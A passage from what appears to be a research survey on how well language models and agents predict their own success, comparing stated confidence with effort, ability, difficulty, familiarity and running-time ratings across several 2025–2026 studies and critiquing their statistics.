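Telling the reviewer to find bugs lowered GPT's forecasts almost uniformly, by 11 points on successes and 12 points on failures. Its expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30, but fitting a simple rescaling to the ordinary forecasts reduced the error to 0.01. If ratings with an AUROC of 0.58 follow the bell-curve model, about two thirds of the rescaled forecasts will lie between 29% and 42%. These forecasts are well calibrated, but they add little to knowing that GPT solves about a third of such tasks. For Claude and Gemini, looking for bugs lowered the forecasts more on failures than on successes (16 points against 8 for Claude, and 18 against 5 for Gemini). This kind of change improves ranking, but neither difference was statistically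 significant.

Forecasts made partway through the work show most clearly why forecasts shouldn't be judged by their averages. When the second agent read the record of Claude's work a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, its mean forecast fell from 58% to 37% to 17%. The later means were closer to the 27% of tasks that Claude solved, but the forecasts became worse at distinguishing those tasks from the ones it failed. Their AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52, and confidence dropped slightly more on the tasks that Claude went on to solve. The Sonnet models tested by Barkan and colleagues instead grew more confident as they worked. This may be because they were rating their own work, though the models and tasks also differed.

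In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to forecast their success before taking any action on two benchmarks of command-line work. The forecasts were 13 to 41 points too high. The large model GLM-5.2 was the least overconfident, followed by Tmax-9B, a version of the small Qwen3.5-9B trained for such tasks, and then Qwen3.5-9B itself. Brier scores on the easier benchmark, OpenThoughts-TBLite, rank the models in the same order, with GLM-5.2 best. The Brier score is the square of the average gap between forecast and outcome, plus the variance of the individual gaps. The part due to overall optimism is therefore the square of the average gap, and subtracting that gap from every forecast would remove it.

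| Model | Actual success | Average gap | Brier score | Brier score after subtracting the gap | Always forecasting the model's average (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

All three models' uncorrected forecasts are worse than a constant forecast. The correction makes them about as good as one and removes most of the difference between the large model and the small ones. A rescaling that also pulled the forecasts closer together could lower the scores a little further. On one task from the harder benchmark, Qwen and GLM both forecast 88%, but GLM solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none.

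Overall confidence can separate successes from failures well in other settings. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had agents built on five open models answer difficult research questions, mostly by searching the web, and state their confidence at every step. Confidence at the last step had a mean AUROC of 0.85 across 15 combinations of model and benchmark, ranging from 0.74 to 0.92. That is far above the values for code patches. This may be because a search often ends with a page that confirms the answer, whereas a coding agent can't see the tests its patch has to pass.

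No signal had a mean AUROC above 0.60 halfway through the search, and none reached 0.70 even 90% of the way through. Li and colleagues attribute this to agents changing direction. On the BrowseComp benchmark, agents changed approach at least once in 87% of attempts, with an average of 8.5 changes. An agent's confidence in an approach it later drops is a poor predictor of whether its final answer will be correct. The correlation between confidence and correctness stayed below 0.15 before the last change of approach, then rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 within five steps after it.

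### Hard tasks and failing attempts

The 0.85 comes from pooling attempts at different questions, so it may partly reflect which questions are hard rather than which attempts went wrong. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) separates these two effects in ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household chores. The agent, built on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, stated at every step how confident it was that the whole attempt would succeed. *Between-task AUROC* is calculated by replacing each stated confidence with the average for that task, so it reflects only differences between tasks.

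Over the first three steps, the between-task AUROC was 0.825 and the within-task AUROC was 0.606 (95% interval 0.515 to 0.696). The within-task figure uses only the 20 tasks with both successful and failed attempts. With a 14-billion-parameter version of the model, the between-task AUROC was 0.830 and the within-task AUROC was 0.456. Both agents' estimates distinguished well between tasks that were hard and easy for them, but little or not at all between successful and failed attempts at the same task.

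When the smaller model always chose its most probable output, it stated a chance of success of exactly 50% at the first step on each of 64 tasks. It could rank tasks by how likely it was to succeed only after the game had responded to its first action.

Hathidara also compared confidence with a baseline that uses only the step number and rates each later step as less likely to belong to a success. Over all steps, this baseline had an AUROC of 0.817, against 0.740 for the agent's confidence. The baseline works because failed attempts were longer. About 20% of attempts succeeded, but only about 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts, so failed attempts were about four times as long on average. Within tasks, the AUROC was 0.750 for the step number and 0.651 for confidence. In the first three steps, the baseline did no better than chance (0.499), while confidence still had a pooled AUROC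 of 0.689. When attempts were compared at the same task and step number, confidence had an AUROC of 0.633. The agent's stated confidence therefore contains some information that the step number doesn't, but a study that pools all steps will overstate how much. Attempt length could also make a post-task effort rating look more predictive, because a model that has just taken fifty steps has an obvious reason to report high effort.

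### Models that underestimate themselves

In an informal experiment from December 2026, recent models underestimated their own general ability. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, asked models to estimate their score on the Epoch Capability Index, which summarises general ability across many benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5 gave themselves similar scores, although Haiku 5.5 belongs to Anthropic's smallest tier. The models also didn't know which version they were without a system prompt that identified them. Access to the web and to tools for testing themselves barely changed their estimates. Most of that small change came from models working out when their training data ended and inferring that they must be a later release.

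This doesn't contradict the programming experiments, because the two questions require different knowledge. A model has to know which model it is and how it compares with others to place itself on the index, whereas forecasting one task requires it to spot what is difficult about that task. A model could think of itself as last year's version and still miss the detail in a bug report that makes its patch fail. An index estimate also can't show how well a model ranks tasks, since it is one number for all of them.

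Underestimation also occurs on single questions. Nie (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested models on facts about the American economy tied to specific dates, such as month-end share prices. GPT-5 answered 76% correctly but claimed to know only 38%, and it was right on 61% of the facts it said it didn't know. If these figures cover the same facts, nearly everything GPT-5 claimed to know was correct, and the claim has an AUROC of about 0.75 when used as a two-level rating. GPT-5 thus greatly underestimated how much it knew, but its claims still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. Asking whether a model knows a fact differs from asking it to forecast success, though, because a model may call an answer a guess and still rate it as likely to be right.

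Barkan, Kaddour and their colleagues studied programming forecasts from models at least about a year older than Claude Fable 5.2. On BigCodeBench, overconfidence was already shrinking from one Claude model to the next. Subtracting the 30 or 40 percentage points that suited an older model may therefore make a newer model's mildly optimistic forecasts too pessimistic. A few dozen recent successes and failures are enough to estimate roughly the average gap between a model's forecasts and its actual success rate. Measuring how well the forecasts rank tasks by their chance of success takes more data. With 100 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues could barely distinguish an AUROC of 0.62 from guessing.

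## Asking for effort, ability and understanding instead of confidence

In May 2026, Bhattacharyya and colleagues published the most direct test of whether narrow reports predict failure better than an overall forecast. Twelve language models answered questions from 38 tasks and gave seven ratings after each answer. One rating was confidence, so the researchers could compare it with the other six on the same answers. They conclude that effort and ability match or beat confidence in most settings. The evidence for effort is good when many kinds of task are mixed together, but much weaker within one kind of task.

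### Seven ratings after each answer

The six alternatives to confidence come from cognitive appraisal theory, which holds that people's emotions depend on how they judge a situation: how much effort it needs, whether they can cope with it, whether it is pleasant and what it means for their goals. A student who thinks an exam is important and too hard will feel anxious, while one who thinks it is easy may feel bored. The theory is about feelings rather than test scores, but similar judgements appear in research on how people assess their own learning.

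| Rating | Group | What the model had to rate |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | competence | how much effort it expended |
| Understanding | competence | how well it understood the problem |
| Ability | competence | its ability to solve the task |
| Pleasantness | affective | how pleasant the task was |
| Goal relevance | affective | how far the task helped or hindered its goals |
| Self-esteem | affective | how the task affected its self-esteem |
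| Confidence | the comparison | how confident it was that its answer was correct |

The model gave its answer and all the ratings in one reply, with the first six ratings in random order and confidence always last. The prompt did not explain what a model's goals or self-esteem might be. Bhattacharyya and colleagues treat the ratings only as signals and take no position on whether they describe anything inside the model.

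The effort ratings are hard to interpret. Psychologists distinguish the effort a task demands from the effort a person chooses to put in. The researchers wanted to measure chosen effort, because demanded effort would only measure the task's difficulty. But when they scored the ratings, they reversed the effort scale, reasoning that high effort goes with difficult tasks and so with failure. If the models were reporting chosen effort, trying harder could just as well make success more likely. The ratings also correlated only weakly with response length (0.14 on the easier tasks and 0.10 on the harder ones), though that length may not include hidden reasoning.

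Research on people gives no strong reason to expect effort ratings to predict failures better than confidence does. Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hoch and colleagues in which people solved short logic problems. Their confidence was a significantly better predictor of whether they answered correctly than their effort ratings were, though effort better predicted how long they took.

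The tasks cover eight domains, including coding, mathematics, science and understanding people, at two levels of difficulty. The standard tasks come from BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests, and include unscrambling words, finding a checkmate in one move and matching Swedish proverbs with German ones. The hard tasks come from newer benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Each domain has about 400 questions per level. Almost all the questions have a definite right answer, so the results may not apply to writing essays or giving advice.

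Three of the models are proprietary: GPT-5.2 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The other nine are open and range from DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B down to models with 3 or 4 billion parameters.

### The gain over confidence

On the standard tasks, the best rating had an AUROC 10.1 points higher than confidence for the proprietary models and 8.4 points higher for the open ones (a point is 0.01). On the hard tasks, the gains were 6.7 and 8.9 points. The best rating was usually effort or ability. The affective ratings were poor predictors in the larger models.

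Picking the best of seven ratings after seeing the results gives the winner a small advantage here. With 3,200 questions, half of them answered correctly, the standard error of each AUROC is about one point. If all seven ratings were equally good, the highest of seven independent draws from a bell curve would be on average 1.35 standard deviations above the mean, so the best rating would beat confidence by about 1.4 points. Luck therefore can't explain gains of 7 to 10 points. In a single domain of 400 questions, however, the same calculation gives about 4 points, so coming first in one domain is much weaker evidence that a rating is better. Confidence rarely comes first, which is also unsurprising with seven candidates.

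Comparing only effort with confidence avoids most of this problem. Effort still had higher resolution than confidence for all twelve models on the hard tasks and for ten of them on the standard tasks. The two exceptions were GPT-5.2 mini and the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B.

Effort ratings also provide information that confidence ratings don't. Adding effort to a regression that already included confidence raised the pseudo-R² by up to 0.11 on standard tasks and 0.14 on hard ones, with the largest increases among the open models. For the proprietary models, no single rating added as much as 0.05 on the standard tasks, but ability added 0.115 for Claude on the hard ones.

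Effort ratings succeed partly because confidence ratings are bunched together. Of the confidence ratings, 37% were 10 out of 10, whereas only 6% of the effort ratings were 1, the most optimistic value on that scale. Confidence can't separate a right answer from a wrong one when both get a 10. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports even more bunching in small open models, where 87% to 97% of the ratings were at the ceiling and AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.68. Averaged across those models, though, confidence had a correlation of 0.50 with question difficulty. The models therefore have more information about difficulty than their individual ratings show, and a better confidence question might elicit some of it.

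Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested three confidence prompts from earlier research (chain-of-thought, multi-step and top-k) on four of their models. For GPT, ability had an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.88 for multi-step confidence and 0.89 for top-k confidence, so a better confidence prompt closed the gap. For Claude, ability also had an AUROC of 0.89, higher than every confidence prompt. For the Qwen and Llama models, effort had AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.83, well above the confidence prompts.

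Those AUROCs are high partly because the tasks differ so much in difficulty. The comparison used about five tasks from the standard set, and the twelve models' average success rate ranged from 89% on cause and effect to 4% on the pronunciation of Japanese characters. Given these success rates and the number of questions in each task, a rating that only reflected which task a question came from would have an AUROC of about 0.8.

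### Within one kind of task

Mixing tasks also raises the AUROCs in the main results. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that every competence rating predicted failure better in domains where the success rate varied more from task to task, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.54. Their breakdown by kind of task is therefore a stricter test, although it still mixes several tasks of each kind.

They sorted the tasks in five ways, including by type of knowledge, type of reasoning and whether the task calls for quick intuition or slow deliberation. Three language models from outside the study assigned the labels by majority vote, with moderate agreement. The table shows some of the resulting AUROCs, calculated on all twelve models' answers together.

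| Kind of task | Confidence | Effort | Best rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 0.825 | 0.683 | ability, 0.856 |
| Judging against criteria | 0.735 | 0.600 | ability, 0.771 |
| Quick intuition | 0.697 | 0.665 | ability, 0.718 |
| Slow deliberation | 0.638 | 0.722 | effort |
| Knowledge of procedures | 0.681 | 0.769 | effort |
| Deductive reasoning | 0.665 | 0.723 | effort |
| Mathematical reasoning | 0.592 | 0.624 | effort |
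| Causal reasoning | 0.587 | 0.540 | understanding, 0.600 |

Effort beat confidence in 13 of the 17 categories, but its average lead was only 1.8 points (0.682 against 0.664). Choosing the best rating for each category in hindsight raises the lead to 4.6 points. Both leads are much smaller than the gains on the mixed tasks.

How effort compares with confidence also varies widely between models. For Gemini 3 Flash, effort ratings were on average 5 to 12 points better than confidence within categories, depending on how the researchers sorted the tasks. For GPT-5.2 mini, they were 2 to 5 points worse, and even the best rating in each category beat confidence by less than one point. Yet on the hard tasks as a whole, GPT's effort ratings had a resolution of 0.070, against 0.043 for confidence. Its effort ratings therefore seem useful mainly for telling one kind of task from another.

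The researchers attribute the pattern in the table to the effort of looking up a fact, which is about the same whether the model gets it right or wrong. Other evidence also suggests that stated confidence predicts errors well on recall questions. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models 100 trivia questions and found AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94 for plain stated confidence. The models made only nine and eight errors, so these figures are imprecise.

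Bhattacharyya and colleagues' study has only three pure recall tasks. Two are about the periodic table, with average success rates of 93% and 73%. The third consists of obscure factual questions, and most of the models with published figures got only about a fifth of them right. Rating the periodic-table questions higher than the obscure ones would by itself give an AUROC of about 0.7, which accounts for a good part of the 0.88 for ability in this group.

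The results by subject also conflict with a simple rule of asking about effort on reasoning tasks and confidence on recall tasks. On the hard tasks, confidence was most often the best rating in coding, mathematics and multilingual reasoning, all of which need a lot of reasoning. The researchers found no consistent link between subject and best rating.

Scoring each task separately removes the mixing altogether. For each model and task, Bhattacharyya and colleagues took the highest AUROC among the seven ratings, then ran a regression on these maximums. The regression implies an AUROC of about 0.65 for most kinds of reasoning and about 0.78 for recall. Recall errors are thus easier to predict even within a task, but the figure for reasoning is low, and much of its margin over 0.5 could come from choosing the best of seven ratings. With 100 questions, half of them answered correctly, the best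 of seven independent ratings with no predictive value would average 0.58. With 32 questions, the size of the smallest tasks, it would average 0.64. The actual ratings are correlated, which reduces the effect of luck, but the true AUROC for reasoning of a rating chosen in advance is probably lower than 0.65.

### How much of effort is difficulty

Effort might predict failure only because it reflects the question's difficulty. To test this, Bhattacharyya and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7, a more powerful model from outside the study, rate how difficult each question would be for a language model and, separately, for a college graduate. They then measured how much each self-rating added to a regression that already included these difficulty ratings. They ran the same test with prompt and response length. The table gives the added pseudo-R², averaged over the twelve models.

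| Already in the regression | Tasks | Effort | Ability | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and response length | standard | 0.088 | 0.061 | 0.058 |
| Prompt and response length | hard | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.067 |
| Difficulty for language models | standard | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| Difficulty for language models | hard | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Both difficulty ratings | standard | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
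| Both difficulty ratings | hard | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.010 |

After controlling for length, effort adds more predictive power than any other rating. After controlling for difficulty, it adds only about a tenth as much, slightly less than confidence does. On the hard tasks, with both difficulty ratings in the regression, effort was statistically significant for only six of the twelve models. The competence ratings mostly remain significant, as the researchers emphasise, but with thousands of questions even a very small contribution can be significant.

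The twelve models also largely agreed on which tasks took the most effort. On a scale from 0 to 1, their agreement was above 0.8 for effort and just under 0.6 for confidence. We would expect this if effort ratings reflected a difficulty that all the models share. Bhattacharyya and colleagues prefer another explanation, that effort ratings differ more between tasks and so produce a more stable ranking. They also note that larger models reported less effort on the same tasks, which a fixed property of the tasks can't explain. But a general shift like this doesn't help predict which tasks a particular model will fail. Only comparisons between models can establish whether self-reports contain anything specific to the model.

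If effort mostly measures difficulty, it should be less useful when the questions are similar. Difficulty ratings show this weakness. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), models' estimates of how difficult test questions were for students predicted the models' own errors with an AUROC of only about 0.55. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models recognised the hardest tasks from a graduate economics exam, but otherwise their difficulty ratings were barely related to their success.

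*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compares stated confidence with an estimate based on a record of the model's own past attempts. The estimate was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC 0.08 higher overall and 0.05 higher when the difficulty of the question was held constant. More than half of its advantage was therefore unrelated to how difficult the questions were for other models. This kind of test would settle whether the same is true of effort, but Bhattacharyya and colleagues did not calculate AUROC with difficulty held constant, and their regressions suggest that effort would do worse.

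Effort ratings can still be useful in practice because the model gives them along with its answer, with almost no extra computation. An outside difficulty rating requires an extra call to a powerful model for every question. Someone who already has the outside rating, however, would gain little from adding the effort rating.

### Effort ratings as probabilities

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also found that effort was the best calibrated of the ratings. When they converted the ratings into probabilities with min-max scaling, confidence overestimated the success rate by an average of 20 points on the standard tasks and 42 points on the hard ones. The averages were 14 and 39 points for ability, and 0 and 13 points for effort. Effort's average of 0 on the standard tasks includes errors in both directions, such as underestimating Claude's success rate by 17 points and overestimating that of the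 reasoning version of Qwen3-4B by 15.

The next table averages the two parts of the Brier score over the twelve models.

| Rating | Calibration error, standard | Resolution, standard | Calibration error, hard | Resolution, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0.042 | 0.046 |
| Ability | 0.034 | 0.015 | 0.175 | 0.027 |
| Confidence | 0.059 | 0.011 | 0.202 | 0.020 |
| Pleasantness | 0.032 | 0.008 | 0.107 | 0.013 |

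Calibration means little under this convention, as the pleasantness row shows. A model's rating of how pleasant it found a task is not a forecast, yet these ratings have about half the calibration error of confidence ratings. The researchers discount this result because most pleasantness ratings are near the middle of the scale, which keeps them from being far off on average. That objection is weaker for effort, because effort ratings cover the whole scale and have the highest resolution.

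A rating's calibration error minus its resolution is roughly how much its Brier score exceeds that of a constant forecast of the model's average success rate. Confidence is worse than the constant by about 0.05 on the standard tasks and 0.18 on the hard ones, while effort is better by only about 0.004 on both. Matching the constant is still a good result, because the constant requires past results and the effort rating does not. With past results, anyone could rescale either rating to correct its calibration, and then only resolution would matter. Effort's resolution on the hard tasks is 0.046, which is more than twice that of confidence but small compared with the 0.25 that a perfect forecast would reach for a model that is right half the time.

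Scoring errors may have exaggerated the overconfidence, because a model that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident if the scorer marks it wrong. On 43 moral comparisons, five of the models got between 44% and 58% right, about what guessing would give if each question had two options, but Claude got only 2%. A score that far below guessing suggests that the automatic scorer rejected the form of Claude's answers. The researchers also required exact text matches for the mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which they note may be stricter than the original scoring.

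### Asking for confidence last

Because confidence came last, the other ratings may have influenced it. A model that has just rated both its understanding and its ability 9 might also rate its confidence 9 to be consistent, which would make the confidence rating less informative.

To check for such effects, Bhattacharyya and colleagues also had four models give one rating at a time, on the small set of tasks they used to compare confidence prompts. They measured agreement with the original ratings by intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings are identical. It was 0.90 to 0.96 for confidence and 0.91 to 0.94 for effort. Replacing numerical ratings with phrases such as "to a moderate extent" lowered agreement somewhat, to 0.78 to 0.95 across the two ratings.

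The order of the questions therefore probably didn't change the ratings much. However, the researchers did not report how well the separately collected ratings predict failure. When most ratings are close to the top of the scale, changing a 9 to a 10 hardly affects agreement but can change whether one answer ranks above another. When Meyer and colleagues asked again about the same answers using equivalent prompts with different wording, confidence moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. With a cut-off of 80%, 4% to 9% of the decisions changed.

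### Whether ability is a narrow report

Effort is clearly a narrow report, but ability is much closer to an overall forecast. On the ability scale, a 1 means the model thought it was "absolutely unable to solve the task". The overlap is even clearer in the pre-task prompts the researchers used to study when models decline to answer. One prompt is "what do you think of your ability to solve the task correctly?" and another is "How confident are you that you can solve the task correctly?" Anything that raises the answer to one question would probably raise the answer to the other.

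The post-task ratings of ability and confidence are also alike. They are overoptimistic by similar amounts on the hard tasks, and both do best on recall. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) equates a model's perceived capability with its confidence.

Ability and confidence ratings are not interchangeable for every model. On the hard tasks, Claude's ability ratings had a resolution of 0.071, against 0.045 for its confidence ratings. But if ability is an overall forecast in different words, this supports rewording the forecast, not breaking it into parts. The results on factual knowledge would then show one overall forecast beating another, 0.856 to 0.825, with effort far behind. Effort would be the only narrow report that regularly beats confidence. Understanding was the best rating in only two of the 17 categories, analogical and causal reasoning, where it beat confidence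 by 1 to 3 points.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also connect ability with the feeling of knowing, the subject of Koriat's theory. In *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), the model rated that feeling directly, from 0 to 100, before trying to name the answer. The rating did no better than chance, so a question about knowledge can be useless even though it is narrower than a question about success.

### Newer models

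The proprietary models tested in the study were not the strongest available at the time. The researchers used stronger ones, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, to label the tasks, and still stronger models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, have been released since. No replication on any model appears to have come out by early December 2026.

The study gives mixed evidence about whether effort would keep its advantage. Across domains, confidence won most often for GPT and Claude, although effort won most often over all twelve models. On the standard tasks, confidence was better calibrated in larger models and came close to effort. On the hard tasks, it remained much worse calibrated than effort even in the largest models. Newer models will solve many of these hard tasks easily, so a fair repeat would need harder ones.

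## Reports of difficulty, partial knowledge, running time and intended behaviour

If effort ratings predict failure mainly because they reflect difficulty, it might be simpler to ask about difficulty directly. Researchers have also asked models how familiar something is, how long a task will take and how they intend to behave. Most of these experiments test whether a narrow self-report predicts anything, and few compare it with an overall forecast on the same answers, as Bhattacharyya and colleagues did for effort.

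### Difficulty for students and difficulty for models

*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* had 21 models rate the difficulty of 4,183 exam questions. The questions came from the US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge test of English reading, and the verbal and mathematics parts of the SAT. Students had already answered them all, so the researchers knew how hard each one was for people. The models rated each question with the correct answer in view, as a test developer would, and in separate runs answered it without seeing the correct answer.

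The ratings predicted the models' own errors only weakly, with AUROCs from 0.50 for the two Llama 2 models to 0.67 for GPT-5. GPT-5 reached 0.73 on the reading test, but it made only about 33 errors there, so that figure has a standard error of about 0.05.

The researchers conclude that models lack introspection. Their experiment is a poor test of that, because they asked the models to rate how hard the questions were for students. A question about a rare disease can be hard for medical students and easy for a model trained on medical textbooks. Of the third of medical questions that were hardest for students, 70% were answered correctly by more than 90% of the models.

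To measure difficulty for models, the researchers fitted a Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty β:

P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

The correlation between β and difficulty for students was only 0.13 on the medical exam and 0.39 on SAT mathematics. This limits how useful the ratings could be. If a rating is related to β only through difficulty for students, its correlation with β is roughly the product of two correlations:

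(rating with student difficulty) × (student difficulty with β)

This is 0.13 × 0.13, or about 0.02, on the medical exam and 0.41 × 0.39, or about 0.16, on SAT mathematics, which had the highest AUROC of the four exams, at 0.60. Even perfect estimates of how hard the medical questions are for students would do little to predict which ones are hard for models. Showing the model the correct answer may have made its estimates worse, since they then couldn't reflect failed attempts to find the answer.

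The correlation was weak partly because the ratings were noisy. When the researchers averaged each model's ratings over several prompts describing different kinds of student, the mean correlation with student difficulty rose from 0.28 to 0.35.

Difficulty for language models is a much better target. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 rate it, and effort did little to improve predictions of failure once those ratings were included. But the ratings came from a model other than the one being tested, so they show that difficulty predicts failure, not that a model can report what is difficult for itself.

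### Recognising a word without being able to name it

A model can fail because it lacks a piece of knowledge or because it doesn't retrieve knowledge it has. A hint or a list of candidates might be enough to fix the second kind of failure. *Knowing Without Naming* tested whether models' reports reveal which kind it is. Six open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families were given 1,503 English and 903 Chinese dictionary definitions and had to name the word each one described.

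Each model made 21 attempts at each word, one with its most probable output and 20 with random sampling. It also took a multiple-choice test with four options, four times per word, with the correct word in a different position each time. The researchers defined two classes of failure:

- In a *recognition-positive failure*, no acceptable answer appears in any of the 21 attempts, but the model picks the correct word in at least three of the four tests.
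- In a *recognition-negative failure*, no acceptable answer appears in any of the 21 attempts, and the model picks the correct word in at most one of the four tests.

They left out words with exactly two correct picks. Recognition-positive failures were about 11 times as common as recognition-negative ones in English and 5 times as common in Chinese.

In one case, the definition described countries managing their international relations independently. Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" 21 times out of 21, yet it picked "unilateralism" in all four multiple-choice tests. When told that the word begins with u, it answered "unilateralism" 20 times out of 20. Across all the English failures, the models produced the right word 62% of the time when given the first letter, compared with 11% for another 20 samples without a hint. So the models often had usable knowledge of words they couldn't name.

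The models' reports didn't show whether they could recognise the word they had failed to produce. After a wrong answer, the researchers told the model that this was not the word and let it give another word, say that it knew the word but couldn't retrieve it, or say that it didn't know the word. They then divided the odds of an "I know it but can't retrieve it" report when the model could recognise the correct word by the odds when it couldn't. A ratio of 1 means that the report is equally likely in both cases. The pooled odds ratio was 1.06, with a 95% interval of 0.75 to 1.50. Even at 1.50, a model that gave this report for half of the words it couldn't recognise would give it for only 60% of those it could, an AUROC of 0.55.

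How often a model claimed to almost know a word depended mostly on the model's family. When the researchers asked in a new conversation and extended the test to 14 models, Gemma-3-27B claimed to almost know 4 of the 1,503 English words, and Mistral-7B claimed to almost know 1,468.

The researchers also compared three other signals on four of the models. One was P(True), the probability the model gives to its own answer being correct. They got the other two by asking the model, before any attempt, whether it could pick the word out of four options.

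| Signal | Timing | AUROC, failed against successful naming | Recognition-positive against recognition-negative failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | after the answer | 0.72–0.84 | AUROC 0.47–0.61 |
| Could you pick the word? Written rating, 0 to 100 | before | 0.50–0.59 | AUROC 0.48–0.56 |
| Could you pick the word? Probability of "Yes" | before | 0.52–0.70 | above chance in 3 of 8 tests |

This result does not show that the overall forecast is better. P(True) was based on a finished answer, while the other two signals were based only on the definition. Even a perfect P(True) would not separate the two classes of failure, because the answer is wrong in both and P(True) would be zero for both. The narrow question was about recognition, and the models recognised most of the words they failed to name. A model could therefore answer it accurately by saying yes almost every time, which would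 not indicate whether it could name the word.

The table suggests that models lose information when they write down a rating. The written ratings took between 3 and 19 distinct values even when the prompt encouraged the full range, and they did worse than the probability of answering "Yes" to nearly the same question. The result on classes is less firm, because each model had only 18 to 41 recognition-negative failures in English.

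### Familiarity with people and names

The best result for a familiarity question comes from *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), a study of anonymous writing. Models rated their familiarity with particular authors from 0 to 3 and separately tried to identify who had written a text. On peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 76% of reviews by people it had rated 3 and for none by people it had rated 0. Where the researchers could compare them, the ratings predicted success better than other measures of how visible a person was.

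This relationship is far stronger than any of those for difficulty or feeling of knowing, but the rating is about the answer to the task, so someone has to know who wrote a review before asking how familiar the model is with its author. The rating is therefore useful to a reviewer who wonders whether a model could identify them, but not to a person who has an anonymous text and wants to know whether to trust the model's guess.

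The ratings also predicted the success of other models, which suggests that they largely measure how well known a person is. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) supports this reading. Models chose which of two names they recognised better, and the researchers used these choices to rank the names for each model. A model's ranking correlated at about 0.6 with how widely the tested models knew each name, but at about 0 with the model's own record on the names it demonstrably knew. The second correlation may be low partly because it excludes the unknown names, which leaves less variation to predict. But rankings from three companies' models also agreed with each other, at about 0.90, more than any of them agreed with measured recognition.

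Models almost never claimed to recognise an invented name better than a name they knew. Asking a model whether a name is familiar may therefore be a good way to catch questions about things that don't exist, but a much worse way to predict errors about things the model recognises.

Researchers can also measure familiarity from a model's activations before it answers. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, found that such a signal was competitive with other ways of deciding in advance whether to answer, although signals taken after the answer predicted errors better on average.

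### Forecasts of running time

The time an agent takes on a task is related to effort and can be measured. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked three agents how many minutes each of 222 tasks would take them. The tasks came from 18 benchmarks and ranged from exam questions to software projects. In separate runs, the agents did the tasks with no time limit.

| Agent | Forecasts that were too high | Median forecast | Median running time | Typical error |
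|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 3.8 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 2.9 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63% | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 2.6 times |

The agents overestimate how long their own tasks will take, whereas people tend to underestimate. If a longer time suggests a harder task, their time forecasts are pessimistic, while most forecasts of success are optimistic.

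Ofengenden and Andriushchenko separated this bias from sensitivity to the task by fitting

log(forecast) = α + β · log(running time)

A β of 1 means forecasts grow in proportion to running time, and a β of 0 means they don't change with it. β was 0.89 for Sol and Fable and 1.12 for Astra. When one task took ten times as long as another, Sol's forecast was therefore about eight times as long on average. Dividing all of Sol's forecasts by three would remove most of its bias.

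Mixing tasks probably helps here too, because exam questions take minutes and software projects can take hours. In an earlier experiment on a single benchmark, which asks agents to rebuild existing programs, β was only 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.19 for GPT-5.5. Both models forecast roughly an hour and a half for most tasks, but GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes on average. These models were older and gave their forecasts at the start of the run itself, so the type of task may not be the only reason for the difference.

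Ofengenden and Andriushchenko did not test whether the time forecasts predict failure, and it isn't obvious whether failure would go with longer or shorter forecasts. Hathidara's household agent took more steps when it failed. But in a different experiment, in which models rebuilt programs, GPT-5.6 Sol usually stopped after about 30 minutes and scored 82%, while Claude Opus 5 worked for a median of 93 minutes and scored 97%. A short forecast is therefore as ambiguous as a low effort rating.

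In the program-rebuilding experiments, agents also estimated their overall score from 0 to 100 after finishing. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had to base the estimate on their "own sense of effort". They overrated themselves by about 20 points on average, and their estimates had little correlation with their actual scores, so asking about effort in this form didn't make the overall rating informative. When asked simply how well they had done, Sol still overestimated its scores, but Opus 5 usually underestimated its own by more than 10 points. On one task, both guessed around 70%, and the real scores were 7% and 14.5%.

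### Stated intentions and personality scores

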